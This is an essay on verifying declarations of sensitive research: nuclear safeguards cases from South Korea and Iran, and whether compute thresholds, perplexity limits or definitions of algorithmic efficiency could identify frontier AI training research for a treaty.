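Some of the best public evidence that these comparisons work comes from South Korea. Yoon and Shin (2018), in *A Conceptual Design of the Information Analysis System*, report that their country left some government-funded projects out of its declarations and that the IAEA occasionally found them through its own analysis. Both work at KINAC, the government's specialist body, so they were admitting a weakness on their own side. They worried that such omissions would make South Korea look not fully open.

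They don't say how many projects the IAEA found or which sources revealed them. But in response they proposed a system much like the paper-sorting software that KINAC later tested, so KINAC evidently expected public documents to reveal the missing projects and wanted to read them before the IAEA did.

The omissions look like ordinary mistakes, which are to be expected in a country where many researchers may not know they have to report their work. The scientists had government grants and no reason to hide, so they probably published as usual. The IAEA's success shows that it can find forgotten projects of this kind, but it is little evidence that the IAEA can find projects somebody wants to hide. Yoon and Shin's account also doesn't show how many forgotten projects the IAEA missed.

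### The laser experiments

In a more serious case, South Korea disclosed in 2004 that scientists at KAERI, its atomic energy research institute, had secretly enriched uranium with lasers. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes the sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2002 and April 2003 | The IAEA asks to visit KAERI's laser centre, and South Korea refuses both times |
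| 19 February 2004 | South Korea's Additional Protocol enters into force |
| March 2004 | South Korea allows a visit but no environmental samples until it has submitted its declaration, and says the laser enrichment research uses no nuclear material |
| June 2004 | The government learns of the experiments |
| 23 August 2004 | South Korea discloses them with its first declaration |
| 30 August 2004 | Inspectors begin a six-day visit |

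KAERI's scientists ran the experiments in early 2000, vaporising natural uranium metal and using lasers to separate the uranium-235 atoms. From 3.5 kilograms of metal they produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a peak of 77%. It contained roughly 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The IAEA's yardstick for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, more than a million times as much.

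The scientists used nuclear material, so this wasn't a breach of the research clause. South Korea should have reported the uranium and the place where they used it under its ordinary safeguards agreement, which had been in force since 1975.

The Additional Protocol seems to have mattered. Before it came into force, the IAEA had wanted to see the laser centre for more than a year, and South Korea could refuse. Afterwards, inspectors got in within weeks and could expect to take samples once the declaration arrived. Traces of uranium in those samples would probably have revealed the experiments. KAERI told its ministry about them only in late June 2004, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. The prospect of sampling may have prompted the admission, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

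The investigation also turned up older work. In 1997 the IAEA had found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor in Seoul. South Korea at first acknowledged nothing, then admitted in March 2004 that it had separated plutonium in a 1982 experiment. In October 2004, after the IAEA asked about information it had found in open sources, South Korea also disclosed a chemical enrichment experiment that had ended 23 years earlier, in 1981.

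Once South Korea was cooperating, inspectors interviewed scientists, examined records, took photographs and samples, and sealed major parts of the dismantled equipment. They also visited the companies that made the laser components. This was much more than the protocol lets them insist on at a declared research laboratory. In November 2004 the IAEA (2004) announced that its Board shared the Director General's serious concern. The Board did not refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

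KAERI's project originally aimed to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. The IAEA noted that KAERI's continuing work on non-radioactive isotopes involved lasers that could also suit uranium enrichment. If the scientists had stopped at gadolinium and never used uranium, they would still have learned much of the same technique. Inspectors taking swipe samples would have found no uranium and would have had to judge the team's purpose from its papers and its own account.

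### Section T and the computer models

Promises about computer simulations are even harder to check. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, included one. The deal lifted sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Section T of the deal barred work on bomb design, which the Additional Protocol's research clause doesn't cover. Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. Other paragraphs covered equipment, such as systems that set off explosives at many points at once to compress a bomb's core. The deal's Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat, could approve such equipment for other uses and have it monitored, but the deal made no similar exception for the computer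 models.

Section T of the Iran nuclear deal is the closest nuclear precedent for a promise about AI research, because the work it forbids is computation. But it required no declarations and did not mention the IAEA. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, asked the parties to clarify how to verify it. "Our tools are limited," he said in Reuters' *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*, noting that in other sections Iran had promised declarations, safeguards or access.

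Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, argued that Section T lay outside the IAEA's competence, according to Iran News Daily's *IAEA Has No Authority over JCPOA's Section T*. He told TASS, the Russian news agency, that anyone with questions could raise them in the Joint Commission.

The Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, disagreed, arguing that Section T applied everywhere in Iran, including civilian places such as oil-exploration laboratories, which also use multi-point detonation systems. It added that if the Additional Protocol didn't settle a question, the IAEA could demand access under Section Q of the deal, and a refusal could eventually bring back sanctions. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* took a similar view, saying the critics had a point but exaggerated. But Albright (2017), a prominent critic of Iran's nuclear programme, and a co-author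 complained that the IAEA's latest report had made at best a general statement about its monitoring of Section T, while Iran kept insisting that its military sites were off limits.

Carnegie had the better legal argument, I think many lawyers would agree, since a ban that nobody may check makes little sense.

But authority to enter a building helps only if inspectors know which building to enter. Section Q also allowed up to 24 days between a request and access, which is too short to remove every trace of uranium, though anyone can erase a simulation in an afternoon. In June 2025 the IAEA's Director General reported man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian locations that inspectors had visited from 2019, and he linked the sites to Iran's work until the early 2000s.

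The IAEA had learned of Iranian bomb modelling before the deal took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Amano issued a final assessment in 2015 of the possible military side of Iran's programme. In it, the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. Routine inspections had not uncovered the evidence, which came partly from other governments' intelligence.

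The argument over Section T was unresolved when the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities. France, Germany and the United Kingdom then triggered the return of United Nations sanctions, which Iran, Russia and China refuse to recognise. In October 2025 Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended. That November, the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's Board treated the earlier Security Council resolutions as back in effect. At the same meeting, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but full inspections had not resumed.

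### What it takes to hide a project

A government that wants to hide a project from the IAEA has to stop its scientists from publishing, filing patents, working openly with foreigners or buying listed equipment abroad. That is difficult for a large programme, and the lack of publications can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

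A small team doesn't leave such a gap in its publications. About 14 KAERI scientists took part in the laser work with uranium between 1993 and 2000, at an institute that inspectors already knew well. The South Korean government says it didn't know about the work. The scientists could have kept publishing about gadolinium throughout.

A government could also plant misleading papers. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, written for an IAEA symposium, warns that false information could compromise the analysis of open sources, including scientific literature. Text-generating AI makes such papers easy to produce, so analysts will have to spend more time checking that a laboratory and its results are real.

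Secrecy slows some kinds of research more than others. A centrifuge team needs strong alloys, bearings and precision machine tools, and often has to buy them abroad, where an exporter or customs officer may notice. Someone writing a simulation can use a computer the institute already owns.

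## Could frontier AI training research be defined by its size?

Training a leading AI model, unlike running a small simulation, ties up thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so size is an obvious way to define frontier training research. Developers would declare any training run or experiment that used more than a stated amount of compute. Officials wouldn't have to guess what the researchers intended, which is how most disputes about Article 18.a start. Several laws already use compute thresholds, but mostly to regulate finished models.

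### What a threshold means in chips and days

A common yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so it is reasonable to assume a useful rate of about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 40% of the maximum. The length of a run in seconds is then:

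operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An experiment of 10²⁴ operations takes the same time on 1,000 chips.

If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the company would have at most one project to declare in those 29 days. If it were lower, the company could use its 100,000 chips to run a hundred declarable experiments of 10²⁴ operations, or ten thousand of 10²². By comparison, South Korea's atomic energy institute sorts about 900 projects a year.

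A definition based on size also has to specify what counts as one run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty with detailed counting rules. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This includes experiments and large searches, in which a team trains many versions of a model to find the best settings, as well as the final run for a product.

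The draft also closes a loophole in how operations are counted. Many chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but each 8-bit operation is less precise. If a treaty converted all operations to 16-bit equivalents, a developer could roughly halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers. MIRI's rule prevents this by using either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

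### The thresholds that governments have tried

| | Threshold, in operations | Time on 100,000 chips | Covers planned runs? | Covers experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 3 days | Yes, once the developer knows the model will pass the threshold | Not if they stay in the laboratory |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | Only to decide which companies have duties | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 29 days | Only to decide which companies have duties | No |
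| US reporting rule, 2023–2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 29 days, or 42 minutes | Yes | Yes, above the threshold |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Approval from 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | 4 minutes, or 7 hours | Yes | Yes |

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they have to allocate the computing in advance. This comes close to a declaration of planned work, but the Act exempts research and development on models before they reach the market. A company could therefore run a very large experiment and discard the model without notifying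 anybody.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The law covers a company once it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold, but doesn't require the company to list its planned runs. The company's main duties concern safety policies, serious incidents and reports on the models it deploys. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's definition.

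The American federal rule was much closer to Article 2.a.(i). An executive order of October 2023 told companies to report "ongoing or planned activities" in training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects the American reports on nuclear research, proposed that companies report every quarter on any such run they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau finalized its rule.

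In MIRI's draft, an international body would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and governments would ban anything larger. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they describe them as best guesses. The ban would cover DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues kept the same thresholds in their 2026 version.

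MIRI wrote these thresholds for a ban, but they show how low a size rule would have to be set to cover research as well as products. A team with 1,000 chips passes 10²² operations in about seven hours. A declaration rule with that threshold would cover much of a large AI company's everyday work.

Size alone doesn't define AI research, because some large runs have little to do with frontier AI. A company might use 10²⁴ operations to train a weather model. The European and American laws deal with this by covering only general-purpose or "foundation" models, so someone still has to judge the kind of work. MIRI's draft defines AI very broadly, and Scher and colleagues concede that its definition might include spellcheckers, although few spellcheckers would reach 10²² operations.

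### What a size rule would miss

Splitting up the work is the simplest way around a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations per experiment, and a team tests a hundred changes to its training method using 10²⁴ operations each. The team uses 10²⁶ operations in all, but each experiment uses only 1% of the threshold. The team needn't be trying to evade the threshold, since this is a normal way to do research.

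A treaty could instead count all the computing a company uses to improve its models. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define this work in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their work, and that reasonable experts would largely agree on. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves out some safety work and product development, but would rather include too much than too little.

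A requirement to report total computation is harder to evade than a threshold for each training run, but it gives a government less information. A company that reports 3 × 10²⁶ operations of capability research in a quarter discloses how much computation it used but not what it was researching. Article 2.a.(i), by contrast, requires a description of each project.

Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a scheme meant to slow AI down by restricting compute, but riskier for one meant to give early notice, because the earliest work tends to be small. The IAEA, by contrast, wants states to declare a feasibility study even if it produces only a report.

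The thresholds in force may already be too high to cover the leading models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and many took far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, these included models that advanced the frontier. California also counts any later training of the same model, so some of them may still exceed its threshold. But a government that relied on 10²⁶ as a sign of frontier research would probably have missed much of it at one of the three leading companies.

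Part of the reason is that developers now get much of their progress after **pretraining**, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. In **reinforcement learning**, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before, roughly when the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

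A size rule can cover reinforcement learning if it counts every stage of training, as the European and Californian laws do. But if a company adds 10²³ operations of reinforcement learning to a finished model that used 5 × 10²⁵, the total barely changes, even if the result is far more capable. MIRI's separate, lower limit for later training deals with this. It is also unclear whether to count the computing used to generate the model's attempts, which can exceed the computing used to adjust its parameters. The EU Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic training data. Under MIRI's definition, a developer could argue that generating the data doesn't count because it is a separate process that adjusts no parameters.

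Better training methods are a slower problem, but they eventually make any fixed compute threshold outdated. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with the same amount of compute become rapidly more capable as algorithms and data improve.

If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a government would have to cut a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep covering models of the same ability. If the compute fell tenfold a year, the threshold would have to drop to 10²⁴ in the same two years, and 1,000 chips can reach that in a month. Updating a treaty threshold every year or two may not be realistic, since the IAEA's Board has never amended the Additional Protocol's technical lists.

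### Measuring the result instead

A government could avoid having to keep lowering a size threshold by defining frontier research by what it achieves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to pass each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also hoped the field would agree on common limits, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

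This proposal was meant to limit models, but the same measure could define a reporting duty. A company would declare any project that aimed to train a model with a perplexity below a stated figure. The advantage is that a developer could not avoid declaring a project by using a better algorithm to reach the same perplexity with half the compute.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss (also called log-perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, but doesn't know what they will be. A loss of 0.70 is a perplexity of about 2, which means that predicting each **token** (a word or piece of a word) is, on average, about as uncertain as predicting a coin toss.

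OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own software. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the old rate, OpenAI's models would have taken about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate, they would take less than seven weeks, so a yearly declaration like the IAEA's would be too infrequent to be useful.

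The new trend may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued that the jump occurred because OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's test text is small, and that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort the comparison.

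If gw is right, perplexity is a poor way to detect research. OpenAI's researchers would have been making progress for two years while the perplexity of its models hardly changed. An official watching perplexity would have learned about this work only when OpenAI put it all into one large model.

The measure also ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. Mowshowitz found little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, although OpenAI's products improved greatly over that time.

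Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also disclosed Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks to basing a limit on it. In Lorica's summary of Anthropic's argument, a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

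In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave out by comparing models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Private models might behave differently, particularly if a limit drove companies to put all their resources into the later stages of training.

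Perplexity can be compared across companies with two adjustments. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim, another LessWrong contributor, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word document equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one company splits the document into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,800, its loss per token is 0.51, and it seems to be far past Pachocki's window. A regulator can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters instead. It would also need to use the same test text for every company, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could produce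 fairly easily.

Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. If it gives Z zero probability, its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test, though the model may be almost as useful as before.

A developer could be less blatant and train a model with a loss of 0.70 to give a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ to a few tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each occurrence of those tokens would then add −ln(10⁻¹⁰), or about 23, to the sum, and the average loss would rise to about 0.92. At the recent rate of improvement, the model would look about seventeen months out of date.

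Auditors could look for tricks like this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to see whether its hidden ability returns. Larsen and colleagues expect them to catch the most blatant cases, but are less sure that everyone would agree on what counts as gaming. A company might have good research reasons to predict several tokens at once or divide up text in a new way, and its model's perplexity might get worse. A regulator would then have to ask why the company made the change, even though using a number was supposed to avoid questions about motive.

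Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because they want AI development to slow down and think that companies could improve a flawed standard later. They mainly worry that researchers would keep finding better methods and leave them unused until the limit was lifted or somebody broke it. A reporting duty based on perplexity would also miss this research, since a team can develop a method without ever training a model good enough to declare.

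### Could a developer know in advance?

Article 18.a covers a project because of its purpose, so a state can usually tell before work begins whether to declare it. A compute threshold would make this easier to judge in most cases, because a team has to reserve chips before it starts, and the reservation gives the number of operations to within a factor of two or so. Thirty experts who saw the reservation would agree on whether the project crossed the threshold, whereas South Korea's panels couldn't agree unanimously that designing reactor fuel was fuel-cycle research.

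Most of the awkward cases are bookkeeping problems. A team might plan an experiment of 8 × 10²³ operations, like the results and continue to 1.2 × 10²⁴. Or a run might crash halfway and start again, so the company uses 1.5 times the compute on one model. A treaty could settle both cases in a sentence, for example by requiring the company to update its declaration whenever its plan changes and to count the failed attempt. A sentence like that could not settle whether a chemist's solvent study is basic research.

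Perplexity does worse because nobody can measure it until the model exists, though developers can forecast it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company could declare a project based on such a forecast, and an honest forecast would usually be about right for a larger run of a method the company already understood. Forecasts are least reliable for new methods, which a government would most want to hear about early.

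A size rule is also clear when applied to a new method, but the work will usually be too small to declare. A team that tests an idea on 1,000 chips for a day uses about 3.5 × 10²² operations, which is about three thousand times below California's threshold and nearly thirty times below a threshold of 10²⁴. If the idea works, the first project large enough to declare may be the one that uses it in a frontier model.

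## Could work on algorithmic efficiency be defined well enough to declare?

Since a compute threshold misses small experiments, a government that wants early notice of better training methods has to define the work by subject, as Article 18.a does for nuclear research. Two draft AI treaties contain definitions it could borrow. Both definitions concern reducing the resources needed to reach a given ability, but that reduction is hard to measure even after the research has succeeded.

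### How researchers measure efficiency

The usual way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to compare the compute used to train models that reach the same score. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in January 2025, and it scores 60 on some test. In July 2026 another developer reaches 60 with 10²⁴. The compute needed has fallen tenfold in 18 months. That is a factor of about 4.6 a year (10^(12/18)), or a halving roughly every five and a half months.

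Few companies publish how much compute they use, so estimates of efficiency gains rest on a handful of models and can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold gain over a year gives an implausible gain of 5¹², or about 244 million.

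The more careful estimates still differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability in pretraining fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with estimates of roughly three- to fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the training that follows pretraining, and gives 16-fold or 60-fold depending on how the data are combined. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. The best guess in the Epoch AI article is tenfold, with a range from 2 to 50.

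The difference matters a great deal for any threshold. If a model needs 10²⁴ operations today and efficiency improves threefold a year, matching its ability in two years will take about 10²³ operations, or more than a year on eight H100 chips. If efficiency improves 20-fold a year, it will take 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or nine days on the same chips.

The size of a gain also depends on the size of the experiment. In a comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older type of network, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If a treaty made companies declare any method that saves more than, say, 90% of the compute, they would have to declare the transformer based on the larger test but not the smaller one. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold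 for the transformer and later improvements, though 10²³ is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

Some of the gain comes from better training data, such as cleaner text or examples written by a stronger model, rather than from new algorithms. The Epoch AI article suggests that data may account for most of it. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A duty to declare only new algorithms would leave out work on data, but including that work would be awkward. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concedes that an agreement may struggle to define improvements in data, and suggests cruder rules, such as a limit on how much AI-generated text developers may train on.

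### Two definitions

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI methods that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. The definition covers data and sets no minimum size, so a student who makes a data-loading script run 2% faster has arguably made an algorithmic improvement. This breadth causes no problems in the treaty because the term appears in none of its operative articles. The treaty would instead address better algorithms by having governments review the compute limit at least once a year.

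MIRI's 2025 draft agreement does restrict research. Article VIII covers work that would "materially advance toward" artificial superintelligence (ASI) or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it;
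- ways of training models across scattered sites, or of evading the compute thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

"Materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" each need a numerical threshold, and nobody has set one. Twelve improvements of 10% multiply to a factor of 3.1, which is a year of progress on the lower estimates, yet none of them looks dramatic alone. Scher and colleagues describe a much broader ban in their notes than in the clause. They want it to cover any work that could make training cheaper, and they include methods for running a finished model, although the clause mentions only training.

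The draft defines ASI as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Officials can visit a reprocessing plant to help them recognise reprocessing research, but no ASI exists for them to compare a project with when they have to decide whether it leads towards one.

The drafters seem to have expected the wording to be inadequate, because they put more effort into deciding who may interpret it than into the wording itself. Every party would send a representative to a Research Controls division, part of an international technical body. The division would answer researchers' questions, sort restricted research into "Controlled" and "Banned", and move the boundaries as the field changed. In urgent cases the body's Director-General could move them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members, the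 United States and China, would each have a veto.

This is far quicker than the Additional Protocol, whose definition of research has no simple amendment procedure and whose technical lists have not changed since 1997. It also gives officials a great deal of power over what scientists may lawfully do, because a project could be banned a day after it was permitted.

For training runs above 10²² operations, the draft avoids the problem of definition by allowing only techniques on an approved list, which the technical body can extend. A list is easier to apply than a description of forbidden progress, since an inspector only has to check whether a technique is on it, but it works only for runs that somebody already monitors.

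### Six projects and the two-question test

The IAEA's test for nuclear research is whether a project, if it succeeded, would have a direct application that serves a listed nuclear process. An AI version could keep the requirement of a direct application, but the application would have to relate directly, wholly or in part, to training or running general-purpose AI models.

| Project | Direct application? | Relates to general-purpose AI? |
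|---|---|---|
| A new optimizer | Yes | In part, since it works on most neural networks |
| A scaling-law study | Yes, unless the motive is purely scientific | Yes |
| A faster attention routine | Yes | Yes |
| An interpretability method | Yes | Yes for running models, arguable for training them |
| A medical-imaging network | Yes | No, unless the team invents a general training method |
| A general result on fast Fourier transforms | Arguable | Remotely |

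An **optimizer** is the rule for how far to change each of a model's numbers at every step of training. A better one can cut the compute a run needs. It usually works just as well for a speech recogniser or a weather model, so the answer to the AI question is "in part" almost regardless of what its inventors intended.

A **scaling-law study** trains many models of different sizes and measures how performance changes with compute and data. A developer can use the results to decide whether to put the next million chip-hours into a bigger model or more text. The study resembles the IAEA's example of measuring reaction rates for a reprocessing plant, because it produces measurements that engineers can use directly. But a physicist could run the same experiments only to learn why performance changes so smoothly, and could fairly call that basic science.

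Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the others, and a **faster attention routine** gives the same answer in less time, mostly by moving data around the chip more efficiently. It passes both questions easily. But someone who measures efficiency in operations might record no gain, because the routine can do the same arithmetic while leaving the chips idle for less time. A definition therefore has to count time and hardware as well as operations. The compute-cap treaty's wording does this, and Article VIII's "computational resources" probably does too.

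An **interpretability method** helps people find out how a model arrives at its outputs. Work on such methods is safety research if it aims to detect models that deceive their users. The IAEA wants nuclear safety research declared, and by the same reasoning, an AI declaration would include interpretability research. Banning this research would be perverse, and MIRI's draft agreement is partly meant to allow time for it.

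The test is most useful for the medical-imaging network. A program that finds tumours in scans has a direct application, but not to general-purpose AI, and Article VIII lists medical diagnosis among the research it exempts. However, the exemption applies only if the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. A team with few scans might invent a training method that needs only a tenth as many. That method might also work for text, and the team may have no reason to check whether it does.

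A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. Engineers use it in phone networks, medical scanners, simulations and some neural networks. A proof that it takes fewer steps than people thought is mathematics, so the exemption for "theoretical or basic scientific research" would cover the proof if an AI treaty copied that phrase. Fast code based on the proof has a direct application, and a small part of that application is AI. Officials would want the code declared under the IAEA's "in part" reading, but not under the nuclear treaty's phrase "specifically related".

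Only the nuclear question separates the reprocessing work from the medical work in the IAEA's pair of chemistry projects. It works because hardly anyone develops a process for extracting plutonium from used fuel for an unrelated reason.

Training a neural network isn't specific in that way. A hospital, a bank and a frontier AI company may all use the same optimizer, software and kind of chip. If the AI question asks about training neural networks, nearly all of machine learning would qualify. If it asks about training frontier models, an honest university researcher will answer no to almost everything, including some ideas that frontier companies later adopt. The AI question excludes the tumour detector and probably the Fourier transform, but it doesn't distinguish among the optimizer, the attention routine and thousands of similar projects.

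The history of today's models suggests that asking about a project's purpose would often miss relevant work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces where the methods in two leading open models came from. Llama 3, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both split text into tokens with a technique that British academics published in 2015 for translating rare words. DeepSeek-V3 also uses a technique from 2014, three years before the transformer, for getting more speed out of graphics chips. Officials would have had no good reason to ask the researchers behind either technique to declare their work as frontier AI research.

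A more practical test would be based on what the team ran. The British nuclear regulator already takes a similar approach, asking laboratories to report work with materials that simulate nuclear material, whatever the purpose. An AI rule could depend on whether the researchers tested their method on a general-purpose language model. That would classify most optimizers and attention routines without asking about motive, and an inspector could check the answer against the code, though the rule would still have missed the 2015 translation paper.

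### Would a compute floor catch the work?

A government could also ask for declarations only of efficiency research that uses more than a certain amount of compute. Barnett's study is the best evidence on where that threshold would fall.

He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their immediate predecessors. For each one, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the original paper. Where he could, he also worked out the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most of the nine were ways of spreading work over many chips, which a team can test without training a whole model.

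Barnett asked what researchers could still invent under a cap on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and he concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures also show how many of the papers would have crossed a reporting floor. The counts below come from his full list, and the times assume the useful chip speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

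| Floor, in operations | Time on eight H100s | Published before 2024 (28) | Published in 2024 (8) | All (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 4 days | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 10²² | 36 days | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 10²³ | 1 year | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 10²⁴ | 10 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A declaration threshold of 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training runs, would have covered none of the innovations. A threshold of 10²² would have missed two-thirds of them, including the transformer. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, and eight modern H100s could repeat all of their experiments in three and a half hours.

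A floor of 10²² operations would do better on recent work, catching seven of the eight innovations from 2024. Barnett found that the compute used for innovations, excluding those that needed a negligible amount, grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use 10²⁴ operations. But eight papers is a tiny sample, and five of them came from DeepSeek, which any government would already have on its list. The trend could also reverse, because researchers who had to declare work above a certain size would have some reason to stay below it.

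The published figures also understate the compute the teams used, because they leave out failed experiments. Even if every team had used ten times as much as it published, a floor of 10²² would have caught only 18 of the 36. Barnett couldn't study the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining, where much of the recent progress has been.

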